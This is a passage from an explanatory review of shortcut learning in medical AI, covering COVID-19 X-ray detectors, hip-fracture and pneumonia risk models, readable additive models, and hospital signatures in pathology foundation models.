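The first network ranked patients perfectly on new images from its own two sources and worse than chance on images from elsewhere. The perfect score is itself suspicious, because radiologists can't reliably diagnose COVID-19 from an X-ray alone. Maguolo and Nanni mention an Italian team that collected all its own images, both positive and negative, and reported an AUC of 0.80.

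For the second network, both kinds of image came from the same regional health system, and the same team prepared them. This helped, but a large gap remained. The pneumonia images predated the pandemic, so equipment and procedures may have changed. The researchers also suggest that a hospital might have reserved one X-ray machine for its COVID-19 ward, or that sicker patients were X-rayed lying down.

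The Valencia network correctly identified 88 percent of COVID-19 images from Arkansas, which it had not been trained on, while the Hannover network identified 68 percent. Ben Ahmed and colleagues take this as a sign that some misleading cues carry over from one source to another. However, all the Arkansas patients had COVID-19, so a network that labelled more images as positive would also have done better.

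The team then adapted the Hannover network using 80 COVID-19 images from Valencia and 80 pneumonia images from CheXpert. Its accuracy on those two sources improved, but all the images for each diagnosis again came from a single source, so the network may just have learned to tell the two new sources apart. Heat maps from before and after the adaptation were inconclusive.

### The same disease on different machines

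Differences between X-ray machines can cause such a drop even without a shortcut. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, collected X-rays from two Spanish hospitals and three makes of machine. Half of the images in every group showed COVID-19, so neither the hospital nor the machine helped predict the diagnosis.

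They trained a network on 300 images from a Fujifilm machine at the first hospital. Its AUC fell by 0.098 on images from the same model of machine at the second hospital, and by another 0.091 on images from a Carestream machine there. On images from a General Electric machine, the network did no better than chance. The researchers mainly blame the response function, which determines how X-ray exposure becomes brightness in the image. It is logarithmic in the Fujifilm and Carestream machines but linear in the General Electric one.

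This network depended on its training context without using a spurious cue. It needed images from a certain type of machine, even though the machine type had never helped it predict the diagnosis. Differences between machines could therefore explain part of the drop that Ben Ahmed and colleagues found, but they do not explain the perfect score on familiar sources well.

On images from the network's own hospital, its heat maps highlighted the cloudy patches in the lungs of COVID-19 patients and nothing in healthy patients. The researchers concluded that it had learned real signs of the disease. It may have, but the maps could not show that it would recognise those signs only on images from certain machines. The problem showed up when the team grouped images by the features the network extracted from them. The groups matched the make of machine rather than the diagnosis, even after the team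 cropped the images to the centre.

Training on X-rays from more hospitals has had limited benefit. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten detectors on X-rays from 25 British hospitals. The detectors performed about as well as radiologists on British patients but poorly on patients abroad.

### Whether heat maps would have been enough

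Heat maps could have shown signs of a problem with some of the 2020 detectors without any external test. Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, retrained three published detectors on COVIDx. A clinical review of 500 heat maps for COVIDx test images found that they commonly highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the hazy patches across both lungs that are typical of COVID-19. The detectors then performed poorly on outside data.

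| Accuracy of | COVIDx test | Other public data | Leeds hospital data |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-Net | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| DarkCovidNet | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| CoroNet | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Random guessing among three possible diagnoses would get about a third right. Shortcuts probably don't account for the whole drop, because the outside data were also harder. COVIDx used a very loose definition of pneumonia, and its healthy patients had no other lung disease.

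But few developers examined heat maps this thoroughly. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* (Antony, Kakileti and colleagues, 2023) found that most proposed detectors came with maps of a few images or none at all. COVID-Net's developers used an explanation method to audit it and published it anyway. Janizek warns that a detector can appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only when many are examined.

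Even a large set of heat maps can be falsely reassuring. Sadre and colleagues' maps typically highlighted the lungs when they were visible, although a network could do almost as well without the lungs. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* tested whether heat maps from two networks trained at NIH could identify wrong diagnoses at hospitals in California and Vietnam. False alarms usually had maps as anatomically plausible as those of correct findings. Adding the maps to an error detector based on the network's own confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011. Researchers can judge heat maps more directly by planting a cue themselves, because they then know what the maps should show.

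A heat map helped identify the text markers as a possible shortcut, but the swap was needed to show that the text affected the output. If the shortcut were a patient's position or a machine's response function, a heat map might not have helped identify it at all.

The Washington team already suspected a problem because of how the datasets were assembled, and the external failure prompted them to look for specific cues. Maguolo and Nanni also didn't need a failure at a new hospital to suspect a problem. A suspiciously good score can also be a warning. *COVID-19 Detection Through Transfer Learning Using Multimodal Imaging Data* reports "unrealistically high" accuracy with one set of negative images and a switch to NIH's, which looked more like the COVID-19 images. The positive and negative images still came from different sources.

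In only one case did an explanation expose the cue without an external test or any record of the sources. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, combined images from NIH and Cohen's repository and classified them using PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. Accuracy averaged over sick and healthy patients was 88.6 percent, but the false positive rate among the images from Cohen's repository was 40 percent. Their explanation method shows which parts of two images make a model treat them as similar, and for pairs of COVID-19 images it highlighted the text. However, the researchers had deliberately recreated the data problem of 2020, so they were looking for a cue of this kind.

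Researchers still combine these collections. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026) trained a COVID-19 detector on four public datasets, including Cohen's and NIH's. The study excluded children and duplicate images, but warned that some patients might still appear in both the training and test data.

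## Hip fractures and pneumonia risk: dependence on how patients are treated

The COVID-19 detectors could take shortcuts because their developers had combined images from unrelated sources. The records of a single hospital also contain misleading cues, because staff decide who gets a scan, on which machine and how urgently based on what they already suspect. A model trained on these records may learn to recognise the suspicion instead of the disease. Researchers have documented this in hip X-rays and in tabular data on pneumonia patients.

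### What a hip X-ray reveals about the hospital

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) studied 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3 percent of which showed a fracture. Each X-ray came with five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital had handled the case, including the scanner, department, technician, radiation dose and whether the doctor had ordered the scan as a priority.

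The team trained one model to predict fractures from the image and 19 others to predict these facts. All 20 did better than chance. The models told the two most common scanners apart with an AUC of 1.00, and they predicted priority orders about as well as fractures, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.78.

Most of these facts were also linked to fractures. The researchers could predict fractures with an AUC of 0.89 using only how the hospital had handled the case up to the time of the scan. Adding the image did not improve the AUC. The researchers still had to find out whether the fracture model used these cues.

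### Balancing the test set

In the earlier pneumonia study, the researchers balanced the training data and trained new networks, whereas Badgeley and colleagues left their fracture model unchanged and balanced only the test data.

The two hypothetical clinics show why this works. A classifier that used only clinic A's letter had an AUC of 0.80, because clinic A supplied 160 of the 200 sick test patients but only 40 of the 200 healthy ones. If we keep only 40 sick and 40 healthy patients from each clinic, half of each group has the letter, so the letter no longer separates sick from healthy and the AUC falls to 0.5. A classifier that recognised the disease itself would score about as well as before, because the signs of disease in the remaining images haven't changed.

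Few patients match exactly on many variables, so the team used Gower's distance, which measures how much two patients differ across all the chosen variables. For each of the 207 fracture images in the test set, they looked for the most similar unused image without a fracture. Because fractures were rare, they had 5,763 candidates.

| Non-fracture images in the test set | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
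| All of them (the ordinary test) | 0.78 |
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

Randomly selecting a smaller test set, half of it fractures, barely changed the AUC. Matching on age and sex also changed little, so a developer who balanced only those two variables would have found nothing wrong. With everything matched, the model did no better than chance (95 percent confidence interval for the AUC, 0.46 to 0.58). It had been predicting fractures mainly from the patients' circumstances and how the hospital handled them.

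The result does not isolate the effect of the scanner or any other single variable. Matching on symptoms also happened to equalise the fracture rates among patients imaged on the two most common scanners, so even the drop to 0.67 may be partly due to the scanner.

The test requires only the model's scores and the patients' records, not a heat map, so it works for both visible and diffuse cues. However, it works only if someone recorded the variable, and in 2019 the largest public X-ray collections did not include the scanner settings or the details of the X-ray order.

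### Why this model missed the fractures

Matching could also make the images themselves harder to read, because frail patients who have recently fallen may have difficult X-rays even without a fracture. To test whether a better detector would still perform well, Badgeley and colleagues repeated the comparison on one that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls. The Australian data had fewer variables to match on, so the check was less thorough, but it suggests that a model can detect hip fractures without relying on these cues.

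The Mount Sinai model had much less chance than the Australian detector of learning what a fracture looks like. It trained on only 572 fracture images, shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, with labels that software had extracted from doctors' notes. The team used a network trained on everyday photographs to describe each X-ray by 2,048 features, then condensed these into the ten combinations that captured the most variation between images. A simple statistical model predicted fractures from those ten numbers. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. A thin crack in a bone changes an image far less than a different scanner does, so condensing the features probably removed much of the evidence of fractures. The Australian detector first cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

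Badgeley and colleagues accept that a model working on its own could benefit from using the patient's circumstances. This becomes a problem when a doctor combines the model's score with other evidence. If the score is high partly because of signs that the patient fell, and the doctor also knows about the fall, the doctor counts it twice. The researchers simulated this by combining the image model's score with the patient variables as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, but the doctor would have no way of knowing how much of the score was new information.

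### Machines of the same model

Differences between machines can be a cue even when a study uses only one model of machine. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, showed this for photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the sound waves the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. They found that four machines of the same model differed in their noise patterns, sensor faults and laser energies.

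Two of the machines supplied images of 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that often affects the legs. After the team corrected the known artefacts, a network still identified which machine had produced an image with an AUC of 1.0. With images taken at several wavelengths of light, a 3 by 3 millimetre patch was enough for an AUC of 0.98.

The researchers then trained networks to detect the disease, varying how strongly the diagnosis was correlated with the machine. The networks were biased even at a correlation of 0.25. If half of the people are sick and each machine scans half of the people, one machine scans 62.5 percent of the sick and 37.5 percent of the healthy at that correlation. Such an imbalance could easily arise when clinics recruit different kinds of patient. At a correlation of 1, the networks relied entirely on which machine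 was used. A network trained without the correlation performed consistently whichever way the diagnosis and machine were correlated in the test data.

Without the shortcut, the heat maps highlighted mainly the central tissue. As the shortcut grew stronger, they increasingly highlighted noise, including areas above the skin. The researchers could see this shift clearly because they had an unbiased network for comparison and averaged the maps over a whole test set. A developer with only one biased network would have no such comparison and might not know where the machine's noise appears.

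The two scanners were different versions of the same machine model, so identical ones might be harder to tell apart. But even a single machine can create a shortcut as its sensors age. If a study scans its sick patients one year and its healthy volunteers the next, the machine's condition becomes a clue to the diagnosis. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025) reported in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* that patients' own traits can also act as shortcuts with the same imaging method.

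### The asthma rule

Balancing worked for the hip X-rays because the hospital had recorded how it handled each case. In a mid-1990s project on pneumonia, the models' inputs left out the treatment that patients received. The researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. In 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, described what had happened and used one of the project's datasets again. The dataset covered 14,199 patients, about 11 percent of whom had died.

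The most accurate models in the original project were neural networks. Another method produced rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked the doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often send them straight to intensive care. The doctors reasoned that this care was effective enough to make these patients less likely to die than others with pneumonia.

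The rule was correct for the patients in the data, so a model that used it would have done well on held-out patients. It might also have done well at another hospital, if doctors there treated people with asthma as urgently. The intended use was dangerous because a hospital that sent asthma patients home based on their low predicted risk would take away the care that had made the risk low. Caruana notes that the same prediction would be useful to an insurer estimating how many patients will survive. Whether the rule is a shortcut therefore depends on the decision people base on it.

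The team assumed that the neural network had learned the rule too. They could have tested this by changing the asthma entry in patients' records and comparing the network's outputs. They also knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but they decided against using the network because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had thought to look for. If pregnant women also got especially intensive care, for example, the network might recommend not admitting them.

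The team chose logistic regression, which gives each variable a single weight. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but the team could see that weight and change it. Logistic regression was less accurate than the neural network. On one of the project's datasets its AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the neural network, though the gap was about 0.02 on the dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reused.

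### Risk as a sum of curves

A generalized additive model, or GAM, is almost as easy to read as logistic regression but replaces each weight with a curve. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains, GAMs are a broad family that includes linear models and simple scoring systems. For pneumonia, the model has the form

log-odds of death = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(temperature) + …

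The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. Each function *f* depends on one variable, so its graph shows how much any value raises or lowers the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues built these functions from many small decision trees. They also added ten terms for pairs of variables, such as age and cancer, which they displayed as coloured grids.

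A baseline risk of 10 percent corresponds to log-odds of −2.20. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the predicted risk to 13.6 percent. In a later GAM for pneumonia, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, found that asthma lowered the odds of death by 20 percent, which changes the log-odds by −0.22. Adding that term lowers the 86-year-old's predicted risk to 11.2 percent.

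Caruana and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly above logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest (0.846), which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read. Its graphs also showed problems that the 1990s rules had not. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to protect patients, probably because doctors also treated these patients sooner and more intensively.

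The graph for heart rate showed that the model also depended on how the data were recorded. About 91 percent of patients had a recorded rate of 0, and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Apparently the people who compiled the data had entered 0 for every normal or unmeasured rate. At a hospital that records the actual number, most patients' rates would fall in a range for which the model had no training data.

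People can repair a GAM by deleting a term or redrawing its curve. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions as a whole. But if almost all the asthma patients got prompt care, the data can't show how high their risk would be without it, and whoever redraws the term has to supply that figure from medical knowledge. According to Caruana, removing the asthma column before training doesn't solve the problem either, because a model might recover part of the effect from related entries, such as wheezing.

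These patterns persist in more recent data. Lengerich and colleagues fitted GAMs to three decades of intensive-care records from one hospital. In every period, patients with a blood sodium level above 155 milliequivalents per litre had a lower risk of death than patients at 145, although the higher level is more dangerous if untreated. Treatment records show that staff gave more water and electrolytes once sodium passed about 150, which supports the explanation that the sickest patients got more help.

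### The argument for readable models

Rejecting the neural network was consistent with the broader argument Rudin (2018) later made in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that people should build models they can read instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. An explanation that matched a model's calculation in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. A simpler explanation may also match the model's predictions by using different features. For example, if a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, which are correlated with race, an explanation based on race could reproduce most of its predictions even though the model never uses race.

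Rudin has a similar objection to heat maps. In one example, a network's maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight nearly the same parts of a picture of a dog. The maps show which parts of the picture the network uses, but not how it uses them.

Rudin argues that the common belief that readable models are less accurate is a myth for tables of meaningful variables, and cites a rearrest model with three short rules that is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system with more than 130 inputs. Rudin also argues more generally that if many different models fit the same data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. Underspecification would then make it easier to find a readable replacement for a neural network, even though it also makes it hard to know what the network has learned.

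The pneumonia results support Rudin's claim about accuracy, as does a later study from a German hospital. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, built a GAM to predict which patients would return to intensive care within three days. Its AUC was 0.680, compared with 0.665 for a strong black-box method, and the difference was well within the margin of error.

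### Curves that nobody questions

A readable model helps only if someone recognises what is wrong with it. Anyone might question the asthma rule, but judging other curves takes expertise. In the German study, two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed in advance on what would count as a problem, then discussed every curve and removed the problematic ones. To make this feasible, they had first limited a set of 1,423 features to at most 80 curves and 20 grids. Caruana and colleagues' second model, for hospital readmissions, had more than 4,000 terms, and they showed only the six most important ones for each of three patients.

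Doctors can generally read the curves. In a test reported in Hegselmann's *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, doctors judged 83 percent of statements about the curves correctly, although they had more difficulty with complicated ones. But people who can read a model may still miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) describes experiments with 3,800 people who saw either a transparent model or an identical one with its workings hidden. Those who saw the transparent model were worse at detecting and correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information. However, they were judging predictions rather than inspecting a model's curves before anyone used it.

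Software can do part of the search. Lengerich and colleagues developed statistical tests that find sudden jumps in a curve and places where it changes direction. These tests would flag the sodium curve but not the asthma term, because a yes-or-no variable has only two values and so no curve to test. Catching the asthma term still requires someone who knows that asthma should not protect a patient.

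Correlated variables can also hide an effect. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared two GAMs that predicted rearrest with almost the same accuracy. The first used many variables and showed a clear effect of race, while the second relied mainly on a few strong variables and showed little or none. The second model could still have picked up racial differences through variables correlated with race, but a person checking its graph for race would see nothing suspicious.

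What a GAM reveals also depends on how its curves are drawn. In one set of intensive-care records, staff had rarely measured how well the healthier patients absorbed oxygen, and the missing values were filled in with the average, 332. Chang and colleagues found that GAMs built from decision trees showed a sharp drop in predicted risk at exactly 332. A GAM with smooth curves blurred the drop and underestimated the risk of patients with nearby values. Tree-based curves also dipped near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) reports drops at the same values and attributes them to treatments that doctors probably start at those levels.

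Images are a harder problem, because a curve for each pixel would mean nothing to a doctor. Rudin acknowledges that there is no clear definition of a readable image model and suggests networks that compare parts of a new image with typical parts of training images. Such a network might classify a bird by how closely its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. A visible cue, such as a metal token, would be easy to spot among the typical parts. With a diffuse cue, however, the network might match two patches of lung because they came from the same scanner, and a doctor would see only that the patches looked similar. Rudin remarks that a readable model would have exposed the use of the word "portable" in the Mount Sinai chest X-rays. This is therefore plausible for the printed word, but much less so for the differences between scanners.

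## Hospital signatures in pathology foundation models

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope, and software can now analyse scans of those slices. The scans carry site signatures, much as chest X-rays do. Developers in pathology usually add a small classifier to a foundation model that another group trained on a vast number of tissue images, rather than train an image network from scratch. Any hospital signature in the foundation model's output therefore reaches every product built on it.

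### From tissue to vector

After a biopsy, a laboratory preserves the tissue in a fixative, cuts it into slices thin enough to let light through, and stains them. The usual stain combines two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other material pink. A scanner then photographs the slide at high magnification.

In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) attribute the differences between hospitals' images to how the hospitals cut, fix, stain and scan tissue, and partly to their patients. Some of these differences are easy to see. In examples from *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026), lymph-node tissue from a hospital in Utrecht is markedly more purple than tissue from one in Nijmegen.

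A whole scan is too large to analyse at once, so software cuts it into small squares called patches. In the usual procedure, described in a presentation from the Mayo Foundation (2026), an image network called an encoder turns each patch, typically 224 by 224 pixels, into a list of numbers called a vector, and developers train their own models on these vectors. In the encoders that Grisi and colleagues tested, each vector has between 384 and 4,608 numbers. No single number represents anything as simple as the size of a nucleus, but patches that the encoder treats as similar get vectors that lie close together.

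Most of these encoders learn without diagnostic labels. In one common method, the network receives two altered crops of the same patch and learns to give them similar vectors. Both crops have the same stain and come from the same scanner, so traces of the stain or scanner can help the network match them. Grisi and colleagues explain that this kind of training rewards features that recur in the data, whether biological or technical.

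### Counting neighbours

To find out whether tissue or hospital has more influence on where a vector lies, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten public foundation models. They assembled 2,000 patches from patients with five types of cancer (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach), supplied by five hospitals and tissue banks. For each patch they found the 50 others with the nearest vectors. They then calculated a robustness index,

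*R* = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same hospital,

with both counts added up over all patches. An index above 1 means that cancer type has more influence than the hospital.

Suppose the eight nearest neighbours of a breast patch from hospital A are three breast and three colon patches from A, and one breast and one lung patch from B. Four neighbours match its cancer type and six match its hospital, so the index for this patch alone is 4/6, or 0.67.

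Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had the lowest, at 0.74. A simple classifier could predict the hospital from the vectors with 93 to 99 percent accuracy, depending on the model. It was less accurate at predicting the cancer type. With Phikon-v2, it was right about the hospital 99 percent of the time and about the cancer type 83 percent. Part of that gap may be unavoidable, since some patches contain too little to show which organ they came from.

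To find out what caused the errors, the researchers also gave each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours and, when that was wrong, checked where the misleading neighbours came from. They used only breast and colon patches, which all five sources had supplied, so by chance a fifth of the misleading neighbours should have come from the patch's own hospital. With Phikon-v2, more than 95 percent of the closest misleading neighbours did. Patches were misdiagnosed because they resembled other patches from the same hospital.

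If a neighbour matches on both cancer type and hospital, it counts in both the numerator and the denominator. This moves the index towards 1, even though the match doesn't show whether cancer type or hospital made the patches similar. In the example, six more breast patches from hospital A would raise the index from 4/6 (0.67) to 10/12 (0.83).

### PathoROB

A later version of the index leaves such neighbours out. It is part of PathoROB, a public benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues introduced in a 2025 preprint. Nature Communications published the study in June 2026 as *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*. The benchmark has about 100,000 patches from 34 hospitals, in 28 biological classes such as tumour and normal tissue. The team balanced the data so that a patch's hospital does not help predict its class. In the Camelyon set, for example, the hospitals in Utrecht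 and Nijmegen each supply 5,100 tumour patches and 5,100 normal ones.

The new index counts only two kinds of neighbour, those with the same tissue class from another hospital (*S*) and those with a different class from the same hospital (*D*):

index = *S* / (*S* + *D*).

The index runs from 0, where the hospital dominates, to 1, where biology does. In the example above, *S* is 1 (the breast patch from B) and *D* is 3 (the colon patches from A), so it is 0.25. Patches from the same slide don't count as neighbours, because they would resemble each other anyway.

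PathoROB's other two metrics measure what happens when people use the vectors. The average performance drop shows how much accuracy a classifier loses as the link between hospital and diagnosis in its training data gets stronger. The clustering score tests whether software that groups patches without labels does so by tissue or by hospital. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, report such a grouping for Phikon-v2 on Camelyon slides from five Dutch hospitals. The groups' agreement was 0.46 with the hospitals and 0.00 with the presence of a tumour, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three of the hospitals used the same model of scanner, and their patches formed a single cloud. The other two had different scanners, and each formed its own cloud, so much of the hospital signature in this set may come from the scanner.

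The team also used linear probing, which tests whether a very simple classifier can find a piece of information in the vectors. The foundation model stays fixed. The probe has one weight for each number in the vector and each hospital, and calculates

score for a hospital = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ + *b*,

where *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the numbers in the vector and *b* is a constant. It then picks the hospital with the highest score. Training adjusts only the weights and the constants. Since the probe can do nothing but add up weighted numbers, a high accuracy means that the information is easy to get from the vectors.

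BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several members of the team work, reports that the hospital could be identified with 88 to 98 percent accuracy across the 20 models, compared with 25 to 50 percent by guessing, depending on the dataset. All 20 models had robustness deficits. The best results came from larger models with more varied training data and from models trained on both images and text.

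The table below lists six models that appear in both de Jong and colleagues' study and a later one by Grisi and colleagues. The second column gives the ratio from the first study. The remaining columns give results from the later study on Camelyon, where Grisi and colleagues predicted a patch's hospital and tissue by a vote among its nearest neighbours.

| Model | Original ratio | Hospital identified | Tumour or normal identified | PathoROB index |
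|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.20 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 0.81 |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 94.4% | 98.0% | 0.75 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.52 |
| UNI | 0.88 | 99.9% | 98.2% | 0.11 |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 100.0% | 95.5% | 0.01 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 99.9% | 95.4% | 0.02 |

Both the hospital and the tissue are easy to identify with every model, but the index ranges from almost 0 to 0.81. The index also varies between datasets. Filiot and colleagues found that Phikon-v2 scored 0.02 on Camelyon but 0.77 on tissue from the oesophagus. An encoder trained only on everyday photographs had an index of 0.56 on Camelyon, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology models.

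Such comparisons need some caution, because the index doesn't use every patch. Grisi and colleagues found that most patches in Camelyon have no informative neighbours among the 11 nearest, since the closest patches usually match on both tissue and hospital. Only 10 to 46 percent of patches counted towards the index, and these were different patches for different models. Grisi and colleagues therefore propose a measure that gives every patch a score. It takes the average distance to the five nearest patches with a different tissue class from the same hospital (*d*₁) and to the five nearest with the same class from another hospital (*d*₂):

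margin = (*d*₁ − *d*₂) / (*d*₁ + *d*₂).

The margin is negative if the hospital has more influence than the tissue. The margin ranked the models in much the same order as the index, but it also revealed weaknesses in the best ones. It was zero or less for 9 percent of patches with GenBio-PathFM, the lowest share of the 20 models, and for 99 percent with Hibou-L.

### Present in the vectors or used by the classifier

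A linear probe can show that a hospital signature is present in the vectors, and the robustness index measures how strongly it influences their arrangement. Neither shows whether a cancer classifier built on those vectors uses the signature. To find out, researchers have to change the link between hospital and diagnosis and see whether the classifier's accuracy changes.

In 2024, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues used slides from Nijmegen and Utrecht to build four training sets of 30,000 patches, each half tumour and half normal, with 15,000 patches from each hospital. Nijmegen supplied 50 percent of the tumour patches in the first set, 67 percent in the second, 83 percent in the third and 100 percent in the fourth. The test set was always the same, with every tumour patch from Utrecht and every normal patch from Nijmegen. A classifier that used only the tissue would do equally well on this test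 after training on any of the four sets. If it instead learned only to tell the hospitals apart, training on the fourth set would lead it to classify every patch in that set correctly and every test patch incorrectly.

Accuracy was over 90 percent with the balanced training set, but it fell significantly when Nijmegen supplied 83 percent of the tumours. When Nijmegen supplied all of them, accuracy was below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The classifiers used the hospital signature more as it became a better predictor of the diagnosis.

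A stronger signature did not always mean a larger loss. The hospital was generally easier to identify from the vectors of newer models such as UNI and Virchow than from those of older ones, yet classifiers built on the newer models handled the moderately unbalanced sets slightly better. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, found a similar pattern in the signatures of individual slides. Of seven models, HistoEncoder had vectors that most clearly revealed which slide a patch came from, but it also graded prostate cancer best on slides it had no examples from. That test used only nine slides, all from one hospital, so it is weak evidence about hospital signatures.

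The robustness index predicts the loss of accuracy better. Grisi and colleagues repeated the biased-training experiment with 20 models and three datasets. Models with a higher index lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). Their own margin predicted the loss about as well. For hospitals that supplied no training data, the margin's correlations were lower, at 0.64 to 0.85, probably because other differences between hospitals also affect accuracy there.

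They also criticise PathoROB for calculating the average performance drop as a percentage of the original accuracy. A fall from 60 to 50 percent and a fall from 95 to 79 percent both count as a drop of about 17 percent. In a task with two possible answers, the first classifier now does no better than chance, while the second keeps almost two thirds of its advantage over chance.

BIFOLD describes a case in which a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue. The case shows that such errors can happen, but not how often they happen in clinical products, which depends on how the developers chose the training data.

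### Attempts to remove the signature

The oldest remedy is stain normalization, which adjusts the colours of each patch to match a reference before the foundation model processes it. Kömen and colleagues (2024) tested two standard versions. Without normalization, linear probes on most models identified which of five sites a lung-cancer slide came from with over 90 percent accuracy, and they distinguished the two Dutch hospitals almost perfectly. With normalization, accuracy for most models was still over 80 percent on the five sites and over 97 percent on the Dutch hospitals. The hospital became harder to identify from the distances between vectors, which suggests that normalization removes the most obvious part of the signature but leaves fainter traces that a probe can detect. Normalization also improved tumour classifiers trained on unbalanced data, but those trained on the most unbalanced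 set still did worse than chance.

Batch correction changes the vectors instead of the images. It uses statistics from each hospital, such as its average for each number in the vector, to remove systematic differences between hospitals. BIFOLD reports that repairs made after training can substantially reduce hospital-driven errors but not eliminate them. Ebbert and Della Corte report that combining stain normalization with batch correction still left some loss of accuracy across hospitals.

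Correction can also remove real signs of disease. If one hospital has more sick patients than another, the disease accounts for part of the difference between their average vectors, and making the averages equal would remove that part too. For this reason, de Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully remove a hospital's influence afterwards without introducing bias. Kömen and colleagues also found traces of the hospital signature in many directions of the UNI and Phikon vectors, although they could identify the hospital almost as well from the ten directions in which the vectors varied most as from the full vectors.

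In *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, Zhang (2025) leaves the foundation model unchanged and uses adversarial training to train a small network, called an adapter, that converts the model's vectors into new ones. One classifier predicts the disease from the new vectors and another predicts the hospital. Training improves both classifiers, but the hospital classifier's corrections reach the adapter with their sign reversed, so the adapter changes to make the hospital harder to predict. The disease classifier's corrections preserve the information needed for diagnosis.

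| Foundation model | Hospital accuracy before | Hospital accuracy after | Disease accuracy before | Disease accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 78% | 22% | 93% | 93% |
| Virchow | 71% | 18% | 91% | 91% |
| Phikon | 85% | 45% | 85% | 88% |
| Phikon-v2 | 92% | 48% | 87% | 86% |

With four hospitals, guessing would be right about 25 percent of the time, so the method seems to have hidden the signature completely for UNI and Virchow but only partly for the two Phikon models. However, an adapter can learn to defeat the classifier it trained against without removing the information. A stricter test would train a new hospital classifier on the adapted vectors, and Zhang does not describe one. Bouaziz and Chebouba's similar penalty for chest X-rays removed only part of the signature. The conference version, *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*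 (Zhang, 2026), reports that the method is particularly effective on data outside the training domain. *AdvDINO* (Su, Harary and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sign reversal when training the foundation model itself.

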